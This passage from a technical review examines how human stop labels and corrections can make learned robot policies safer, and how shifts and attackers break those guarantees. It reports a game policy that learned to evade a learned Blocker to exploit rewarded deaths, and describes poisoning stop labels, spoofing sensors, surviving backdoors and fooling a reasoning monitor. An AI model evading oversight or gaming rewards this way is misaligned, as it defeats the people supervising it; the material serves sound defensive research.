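The gate is 1 when the rule applies, such as when the mug is near the plate, and 0 otherwise. The correction cost could be the mug's tilt, and λ sets the weight of task progress. A program checks that the gate and the correction cost together score the robot's behaviour just before the takeover as worse than the person's correction. If they do not, the vision-language model revises the formula. When the rule later detects a problem, the robot considers several chunks of actions, predicts how each would move the objects, and chooses the one with the lowest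 cost.

In a simulated task with a coffee machine, OopsieRecover reached 84% success after eight corrections, while HG-DAgger-style retraining reached 28%. On three physical tasks with three to six corrections each, robots using OopsieRecover completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. These tests included new object positions and new scenes. The simulated results may somewhat overstate OopsieRecover's performance, because in simulation it used the simulator itself to predict what each action would do.

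*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tests an even smaller correction, a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" that a person writes after watching a failed run. A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window. In later runs, the robot adds that movement to the commands from the policy, which is not retrained.

This can fix only one kind of failure. Kwon and colleagues sorted the failures of two VLA models on unfamiliar simulated tasks, and for π₀.₅ the results were:

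- It misunderstood the instruction in 50% of the failing tasks, for example by taking the wrong one of several identical bowls.
- It mistook one object for another in 22%.
- It reached the right object but misjudged how far or how hard to move in 22%.
- It completed one part of the task and abandoned the rest in 7%.

A one-sentence correction about distance and timing can help only with misjudged movements. When Kwon and colleagues moved the base of a physical robot arm, its grasps missed by a similar amount each time. Corrections raised its successes from 10 to 30 out of 30 trials in each of two conditions with familiar objects, and from 2 to 24 with a new object. The arm still failed all 30 trials in each of two longer tasks, folding a shirt and stacking boxes.

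A fixed correction can also spoil runs that would have succeeded. Let *p* be the policy's failure rate, ρ the share of failures that the correction fixes, and β the share of successes that it breaks. The change in the success rate is

*p* × ρ − (1 − *p*) × β.

In a simulated task of putting a mug in a microwave, the policy failed in 9 of 50 runs. The correction fixed 5 of those failures but made 8 of the 41 successful runs fail, so the success rate fell by 6 percentage points. Kwon and colleagues retried only the failed runs in their other simulated tests, so those tests could not show whether the correction also made successful runs fail. When retried with the correction, 65 of 139 failed runs on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones succeeded. Some of them might also have succeeded on a second attempt without it.

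### Effort and gain

The table compares how much people contributed with how much performance improved. The times for RECAP and BEE are upper estimates based on run length and exclude the work of resetting the scene.

| Method and test | Human input for each task | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP, box assembly | 720 trials with takeovers, plus verdicts on 1,200 others | Up to 120 hours of supervised trials | Boxes per hour doubled |
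| BEE, four tasks | About 20 correction runs, then 70 supervised runs (25 in simulation) | Up to 1.5 hours | Success rose from 38.8% to 91.2% |
| RoboPrompt, three tasks with π₀.₅ | Two or three rounds of runs, with 2.86 hints per run at first | Not reported | Success rose by 15.5 points |
| OopsieRecover, three physical tasks | Three to six takeovers with explanations | Not reported | 61.0% of stages completed, against 35.1% for the next-best method |
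| One-sentence correction, familiar objects | One sentence for each failing set of ten trials | 40 to 80 seconds per sentence | Successes rose from 10 to 30 out of 30, in two conditions |

These results suggest that a few corrections are enough when the policy already has the necessary skill and its mistakes follow a pattern. The tasks differ too much to rank the methods. Kwon and colleagues used sentences to correct a repeated grasping error, whereas RECAP improved a ten-minute job with many steps.

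The table also leaves out the training data collected before the corrections. BEE's policies had already learned from 200 to 900 demonstrations per task. RoboPrompt needed 100 demonstrations per task and another 500 recordings to train the model that interprets hints.

### Success rates and unsafe events

All of these studies mainly measured whether or how fast the robot completed its task. Some dangerous events count as failures, such as spilling the coffee in RECAP's espresso test. But pushing too hard or knocking something aside usually doesn't lower the score if the robot still completes the task.

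A higher success rate should still make robots somewhat safer. In Fan and colleagues' simulated tests, described earlier, 22% of successful runs and 58% of failed ones broke a physical limit. If those shares stayed the same, raising success from 50% to 90% would lower the share of unsafe runs from 40% to about 26%. But the shares might change, since RECAP rewards speed and a faster arm can hit things harder.

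Bahety and colleagues directly counted an unsafe event in one experiment. They used a single correction to teach OopsieRecover to avoid a coffee machine's steam handle, then deliberately steered the robot towards the handle in ten new simulated scenes. The method detected the danger and prevented the collision every time. Ten trials are too few to show that the method is highly reliable, because one that works 75% of the time would still succeed in all ten about 6% of the time. The experiment also does not show how often the rule interferes when there is no danger.

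Like the alarm built from stop labels, OopsieRecover's rule detects trouble with a threshold, but it has no guaranteed limit on its miss rate. The threshold is the lowest score in the moments before any recorded takeover at which the rule applied. The rank argument for that alarm does not strictly apply here, because the method writes the rule from the same corrections that set the threshold. Even if it did, eight corrections could limit the average miss rate only to one in nine.

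The number of takeovers or hints may track safety more closely than the success rate does, because a person steps in when something looks wrong, even if the robot might have finished the task. But the count combines dangerous moments with harmless delays, and it can fall simply because the person gets used to the robot or stops paying attention. Labeling each intervention with its reason would make the count much more informative.

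### Corrections that teach bad habits

To show a robot how to recover, a person must usually start from a bad position, so the recording often includes the mistake that led there. If the policy is trained on the whole recording as a good example, it may learn to make the mistake and then correct it.

Training only on the part of a run that the person controlled avoids directly copying the robot's mistake. OopsieRecover also uses the few seconds before a takeover as an example of what to avoid. RECAP can keep the whole run, but its value function should give the mistake a low score and mark it as bad.

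That protection could fail if people always rescue the robot in time. Suppose an arm holds a glass over the edge of a table in 100 runs, and a person steps in each time and completes the task. The value function would learn that this position usually leads to success, even though the glass might have fallen in half the runs without the person. RECAP's autonomous trials reduce this problem because they show what happens without a rescue. For a dangerous task, however, collecting those trials means letting some accidents happen, unless the trials are run in simulation or with a plastic cup.

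People's movements can also be poor examples to copy. Zou and colleagues found that even successful guided runs could contain wobbles, repeated gripper movements and detours. A policy trained on 20 randomly chosen successful runs became jerkier. The researchers therefore kept only runs that resembled an expert demonstration and did not take much longer than usual. Policies trained on 20 runs chosen this way made more progress on all three tasks than those trained on the random selection.

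This filter can reduce safety. A careful recovery from an unusual position may be slow and unlike any demonstration, so the filter could discard the example the robot most needs. Keeping a separate collection of recoveries that a person has checked would avoid this.

### Keeping earlier skills

Training on new data can also make a policy worse at things it could already do. A robot arm retrained on a hundred corrections for handling fragile glasses may start to grip everything that gently, and drop heavy pans. Researchers have several ways to limit this forgetting.

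RECAP starts each round from the original pretrained model and trains it on all the data collected for the task so far. Amin and colleagues found that this helped stop the policy from drifting over several rounds. RoboPrompt fills half of each new training set with the original demonstrations. BEE and OopsieRecover freeze the original model, so engineers can restore its earlier behaviour by switching off the added part.

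Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FailPatch*, also freeze the model, and they train the addition to do nothing when the task is going well. For each task they collected 50 successful and 50 failed runs, without human corrections. A vision-language model marked where each failure began. Training penalised changes to the policy's internal signals before that point. After that point, it moved the signals towards those from similar successful runs. Existing demonstrations showed which actions the changes should produce.

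On four simulated tasks, this raised average success from 49.5% to 60.5%, while retraining the whole model on the demonstrations alone reached 52.75%. It also raised success by 9.5 points in randomised scenes and by 16.7 points on three physical tasks. But the method needs failures to learn from, and 50 failures per task would be unacceptable if each one could injure somebody.

Most of these tests cover only the tasks the researchers were trying to improve, so they would not reveal damage to other skills. A direct check would repeat a fixed set of old tasks after every round, count unsafe events as well as successes, and reject the new policy if either result got worse. RALLY, the method described earlier that searches for hard scenes, already applies this kind of rule to success rates.

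## When new hazards or attackers break the match with the labels

A few dozen stop labels can protect a robot only if five things are true:

1. People recognise danger when they see it.
2. The robot's failures recur in similar forms, so a few examples can represent most of them.
3. Future failures resemble the labelled ones.
4. The alarm sounds early enough for a response.
5. The robot has something safe to do when it sounds.

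In most of Feldman and colleagues' tests, the policy, the room and the labeller stayed the same, so the alarm's five assumptions had a fair chance of holding. A change of surroundings can break any of them by accident, and an attacker can target the weakest one.

### Moving to a new room

People usually recognise danger in places they have never seen. Someone who has only labelled flights around a ladder will still object when a drone heads for a bookcase. But people may miss hazards they can't see, such as a box's slippery surface, and their standards can change. A speed that was fine in an empty room may be unacceptable once children are playing there. Feldman and colleagues assume that the unsafe set stays fixed and leave changing scenes to future work.

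If failures don't recur in similar forms, the stops are far apart, so the threshold distance is large and the alarm sounds over much of the room. The alarm still stays within its limit on missed failures as long as future failures are scattered in the same way. A large threshold is therefore a sign that the robot needs more labels.

### How far the miss rate can rise

The limit on misses holds only if future failures resemble the labelled ones. The total variation distance, *d*, measures how much the distribution of error states has changed. It is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any one set of states. If 30% of the old crashes and 35% of the new ones involve the ladder, *d* is at least 0.05. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

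Feldman and colleagues show that the average share of new error states inside the alarm region is at least

1 − ε − [*N*/(*N* + 1)] × (2*d* − *d*²),

where *N* is the number of stops and ε the target miss rate. (The paper prints the inequality the wrong way round, but its proof gives this direction.) With *N* = 25, ε = 0.05 and *d* = 0.05, the last term is 25/26 × 0.0975, or about 0.094. The allowed miss rate therefore rises from 5% to about 14%.

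*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives the general result behind the formula. The alarm's rank argument works because the new error state could swap places with any old one without changing their joint distribution. After a shift, a swap may change it. Draws from the old and new distributions can be paired so that they match with probability 1 − *d*. A swap involves two such pairs, which both match with probability (1 − *d*)², so it makes a difference with probability at most 1 − (1 − *d*)² = 2*d* − *d*². The new state has *N* + 1 possible places in the line, and *N* of them require a swap.

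This limit is more cautious than necessary. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that a shift can reduce coverage by at most *d*. The same reasoning applies to the stop-label alarm if all the labelled error states come from one distribution, because the alarm region is a set of states and, by definition, the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set differ by at most *d*.

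| Distance *d* | Limit on the average miss rate from the formula | Limit from the simpler argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 10% |
| 0.10 | 23% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 47% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 77% | 55% |
| 1 | None | None |

In practice, nobody knows *d*. The optimal transport paper calls it impractical to estimate without knowing the two distributions' densities, and proposes limits that use unlabelled data instead. These limits are less useful here because *d* compares error states, and someone has to watch the new flights to identify those states.

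*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) compares only the scores. It measures the difference between the share of old scores and the share of new scores that fall below a threshold, and takes the largest difference over all thresholds. This gap is often much smaller than *d*. In one of the paper's examples, the limit based on total variation was useless, but the one based on scores was good enough to guarantee 90% coverage with large samples.

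Many changes leave *d* small. If a drone starts further from the obstacles but still crashes into them in the same way, its error states hardly change. Dropping some measurements can reduce *d* further and never increases it. For example, a change in speed does not affect an alarm that does not use velocity. However, dropping measurements may also cause many more false alarms.

### Familiar crashes in new proportions

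A new setting may change how often each type of failure happens without adding new types. Feldman and colleagues prove that in this case *d* is at most half the sum of the absolute changes in the types' shares. For example, if one type of crash rises from 25% to 50% of all crashes and the only other type falls from 75% to 50%, *d* is at most 0.25.

They tested such changes with the simulated drone and its four unknown pillars. The side of the room where a flight started affected which pillars the drone hit, so they varied the mix of crashes by changing the starting positions. They built alarms from 25 crashes with ε = 0.05, using three mixes of labeled crashes: half from each side, a quarter from one side and three quarters from the other, or all from one side. They tested each alarm on five mixes, with 100 flights per test and ten repetitions.

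When the labels included crashes from both sides, the miss rate stayed near 5% across the new mixtures. In the uneven case, only about six of the 25 labels came from the rarer side. If every later flight started on that side, *d* could be as high as 0.75, and the formula would allow a miss rate of 95%. The actual miss rate was far lower because the alarm's region already covered both kinds of crash.

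When all the labels came from one side, misses rose sharply as crashes on the other side became more common, and the formula's limit was fairly close to the measured miss rate. The rise follows from simple arithmetic. If a quarter of crashes are of a type the alarm always misses, and it misses 5% of the rest, the overall miss rate is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 29%.

So a few labels for each type of failure may matter more than getting the proportions right. The experiment had only two groups of crashes, though, and Feldman and colleagues report only misses, not false alarms. With 25 stops and ε = 0.05, the threshold is the largest of the 25 distances, so the alarm's robustness may have come with more false alarms.

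A new obstacle is harder to handle because none of the labeled crashes involve it. Feldman and colleagues suggest describing the surroundings from the drone's point of view instead of by room coordinates. The alarm might then learn from labels about one table that flying under any table is unsafe. Their alarm for the gate-flying policy already used camera images, but they tested it in only one environment.

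### Too late, or nowhere to go

An alarm can stop preventing accidents even if its miss rate stays the same. The drone that flies at 2 metres per second and responds in 0.1 seconds needs 0.7 metres to stop, but it needs 1.2 metres if a heavier load halves its braking power. A labeller who pressed stop a metre from the ladder left enough room for the light drone but not for the heavy one. The heavy drone therefore hits the ladder, even though the alarm sounds in the same place as before and counts as a success.

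The fallback can go out of date in the same way. Returning to the path of a recorded safe flight is no longer safe if a new obstacle blocks it. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore argues for evaluating alarms together with the actions they trigger. It returns a simulated robot and its policy to a saved state and measures whether intervening would help the robot complete its task. A similar test that counted injuries or damage would show whether stopping or retreating still works after a change.

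### A policy that found the gap by itself

A policy that continues to learn can cause the shift. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) showed this in three Atari games. A person watched a policy learn by trial and error for about four and a half hours. Whenever the policy was about to do something unacceptable, the person blocked the action and substituted a safe one. A neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions, then supervised the policy for another 12 to 24 hours of training.

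In Pong, the person kept the paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders they stopped the player from shooting its own shields. The Blocker prevented every such action in both games. In Pong, it also stopped a policy that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone from doing so.

In Road Runner, the person tried to prevent every death on the first level. Dying there at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the level, which can earn more points than going on to the harder second level. Training therefore rewarded any such death that the Blocker failed to prevent. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the policy learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the coyote to catch it. This probably worked because the position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The death rate rose almost to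 that of a policy with no supervision.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without supervision. Careless labels were therefore a large part of the problem, and correcting them prevented most of the remaining deaths, but not all.

They also worked out how much human time this kind of supervision needs:

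time = seconds per judgement × observations per dangerous one × dangerous examples needed.

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the policy had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was dangerous. Collecting 120 dangerous examples from that policy would take about 110 days. These examples take the least time to collect when a policy is bad, but the failures that matter later are those of the improved policy.

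The same problem affects the retraining methods of the previous section. Wan and colleagues warn that a threshold set by conformal prediction holds for a frozen policy but weakens when training optimises the policy against the alarm. Continuous recalibration can help, but it guarantees the error rate only in the long run. The barrier alarm of Cao and colleagues also depends on the policy it monitors, but their method can retrain the two together. Retraining a drone on corrections will therefore probably require new stop labels as well.

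### What an attacker can do to each assumption

The Road Runner policy took millions of frames to find a gap by chance, but an attacker who knows which failures people have labelled can aim for a different one from the start. In the simulated attacks on a walking robot, for example, a new adversary succeeded mainly by pushing towards the side that the repair had not covered. If none of the failures an attacker causes could have come from the old distribution, *d* is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee. The alarm may still work, because its region extends some way beyond the stored stops.

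Attackers can also deceive the people who are meant to recognise danger. A replay of old footage will fool a remote supervisor who sees only the robot's camera feed. Pilots face a similar problem when someone transmits false satellite signals that are stronger than the real ones. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) calls pilots "potentially vulnerable to deception". The study recorded how quickly student pilots reacted to such attacks in a simulator and which instruments they looked at.

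Attackers can also choose when to strike. An attacker who knows the alarm region could keep a drone just outside it until a crash is unavoidable, or strike when the robot is halfway through a chunk of actions.

An attacker can exploit even a reliable fallback. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that freeze a VLA model or make a robot stop repeatedly by triggering its safety rules. Stopping a robot at a critical moment can do as much harm as making it move. If the fallback always follows a recorded route, an attacker might also put an obstacle on that route and set off the alarm.

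### False labels

Ordinary labelling mistakes are unplanned. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates several kinds, including accidental wrong answers, skipped questions and judgements that give too much weight to the end of a clip. *TREND* (2025) trains three reward models that select reliable-looking labels for one another, and adds a few expert demonstrations. It reports improving the success rate on a simulated drawer-opening task by more than 40%, even though the labels came from an error-prone vision-language model.

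*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) reports that conformal prediction works well despite random label errors, but that an attacker who chooses which labels to change can break the guarantee by changing only a few. Its tests used image classification.

An attacker could weaken the stop-label alarm by adding examples of danger. In the earlier corridor example, a person stopped drones at 1, 1.5, 3 and 7 metres, and with ε = 0.4 the threshold was 1.5 metres. If an attacker adds three more stops, at 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 metres, the distances from each stop to its nearest neighbour become 0.1 (four times), 0.2, 1.5 and 4 metres. With seven stops, *k* is 8 × 0.6 = 4.8, rounded up to 5, so the threshold falls to 0.2 metres. A drone in trouble at 3.5 metres, which is 0.5 metres from the nearest stop, would no longer set off the alarm.

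An attacker could make one kind of failure look more common than it is by adding stops for it, each in a place that is dangerous. Checking the labels one at a time would not reveal the attack, because each label would be correct. Requiring every stop to come from a separate, randomly chosen flight would make the attack harder.

One defence is to divide the labels into groups. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) calibrates a separate predictor on each group and takes a majority vote, so a few bad labels can corrupt only a few votes. The method guarantees reliability against a limited number of changes and works well for classifying images. It would be hard to use with sparse feedback, because an alarm needs at least 19 stops for a 5% miss rate, so five groups would need 95. Dividing 25 stops into five groups of five would raise the smallest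 possible miss rate in each group to 1/6, or about 17%.

Comparisons are open to the same kind of attack. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues study an attacker who intercepts people's answers while a policy is learning from them. The attacker leaves the answers about one chosen behaviour alone and changes the others so that every alternative looks worthless. The paper proves that the policy learns to favour the chosen behaviour. The attacker then has few answers left to change, because once the policy has settled on that behaviour, few of the questions put to people concern anything else.

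The defence raises the estimated value of behaviour that the attacker may have made look bad, so the policy keeps trying it. This provably works if the attacker can change only a limited number of answers and the designer knows roughly what that limit is. The evidence comes from mathematical proofs and simulations without robots. On a real drone, trying more behaviour that people seem to dislike could cause the accidents the feedback was supposed to prevent.

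Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Inject Once Survive Later* that some backdoors survive later training on clean data, so honest corrections may not repair a policy that an attacker has tampered with. If the trigger never appears while people are labelling, the labels will contain no example of the failure it causes.

### False readings

An alarm with perfect labels can still fail if an attacker controls what it measures. If a drone is half a metre from a ladder but reports a distance of three metres, any alarm that relies on the reported distance will classify the drone as safe. Liu, Guo and colleagues counted 58 attacks on robots run by large AI models, of which only four tampered with the robot's estimate of its own position or surroundings. Of the 61 defences in their survey, 46 check or restrict actions. Researchers have therefore worked much more on checking actions than on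 testing whether an attacker can corrupt the information those checks use.

In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a monitor that caught crude tampering with a VLA model's reasoning did no better than chance against an attacker who adapted to it.

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, works out when a monitor can withstand false readings. The paper is about mobile phone networks, but its argument is general. Suppose two sensors measure a drone's distance from a ladder, and one reads 3 metres and the other 0.5. If an attacker may control either sensor, no calculation can determine which reading is false. If there are three sensors and the attacker controls only one, the two correct readings agree, so the monitor can reject the false one.

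In general, if an attacker can control any *q* sensors, the monitor must be able to tell whether the system is safe from the sensors that remain after any 2*q* are removed. If it can't, the attacker can make a safe situation and a dangerous one produce identical readings by falsifying *q* sensors in one and a different *q* in the other. Any monitor using those sensors will then miss some danger or interrupt some safe runs, however much training data it has. The proof that enough sensors guarantee safety assumes noise-free readings, but the impossibility result for too few sensors also holds with noise.

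A few sensors that the attacker cannot tamper with can make a monitor much more robust. In Al-Eryani's example network, three trusted measurements raised the number of corrupted channels that the monitor could tolerate from two to six, because those three were enough to determine the state no matter how many of the others were false. For a drone, the trusted sensor might be a separate distance sensor wired directly to the alarm.

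When the readings are ambiguous, the safest monitor intervenes if any situation consistent with them is dangerous. This monitor never misses a danger, but an attacker can make it intervene needlessly. Even with perfect sensors, an attacker who can push the drone towards the ladder can still force an intervention, but that intervention is justified because the danger is real.

Another check compares the camera images with the robot's own movements. *ActFovea* (2026) uses the arm's joint positions and recent actions to predict how the images should change. If the arm has moved ten centimetres and the image has not changed, the image is probably old. The method targets delayed images, frozen images and small drifts in the commands. It would probably not catch the patterned ball described earlier, because a real ball on the table moves through the image as it should.

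### Noticing a change and labelling again

Feldman and colleagues propose a test for change that uses the alarm's *p*-values. Each time a person stops a new flight, the system measures how typical its error state is of the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, a *p*-value of 0.1 or less should occur about one time in ten, so three in a row would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. The system can track this evidence with an imaginary bet, like the one that Cao and colleagues use, and start a new set of labels when the stake grows too large.

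While the alarm is in use, the test can't show whether anything has changed. A working alarm interrupts most flights before a person would. The remaining failures are the ones it missed, and those always have low *p*-values, even when nothing has changed. A fair test needs some flights in which the alarm runs silently and a person decides when to stop, preferably in simulation.

New labels can go into a separate alarm region, as they can when two labellers disagree. Reaching a 20% miss rate on a new type of stop takes at least four stops of that type, and reaching 10% takes at least nine.

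Alternatively, the engineers could keep the old labels but give them less weight. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* shows that the loss of coverage stays small if the labels furthest from current conditions get little weight. Someone still has to judge which labels are out of date, and giving those labels less weight leaves less data for setting the threshold.

Both approaches handle gradual change much better than an attack, because an attacker may need to succeed only once and the first label of the new failure arrives after the damage is done.

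### Attacking the robot before labelling

Engineers can get labels before an attacker strikes by attacking the robot themselves in simulation. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues similarly suggested that policies should seek out catastrophes early so that people see many examples quickly.

Collecting falls for a person to label could take far fewer runs with an adversary than with random pushes. Random pushes never toppled the simple walking policy described earlier, but the adversary toppled it every time, so about 25 attacked runs would produce 25 falls.

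Failures from attacks would not match the proportions of ordinary failures, and mixing the two could weaken the limit on ordinary misses. Separate regions would avoid this, and the pillar experiment suggests that a modest number of examples of each type can be enough. But a different attacker may find failures that the search missed. After each round of labels, engineers would need to repeat the search with an adversary that tries to cause harm without setting off the alarm.

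Wan and colleagues report that nobody has yet searched systematically for dangerous behaviour that a learned robot checker wrongly accepts. All the accuracy figures in their survey come from cases that no attacker chose.

No published study appears to have attacked a robot guarded by an alarm built from human stop labels, or to have planted false stop labels or takeovers and measured the resulting physical harm. The relevant evidence on attacks comes from video games, image classification, phone networks and mathematical proofs, and the evidence on stop labels comes from drones that were not under attack. A direct test would give the attacker the alarm's labels and threshold, let the robot use its fallback, and count how often someone would have been hurt or something damaged.
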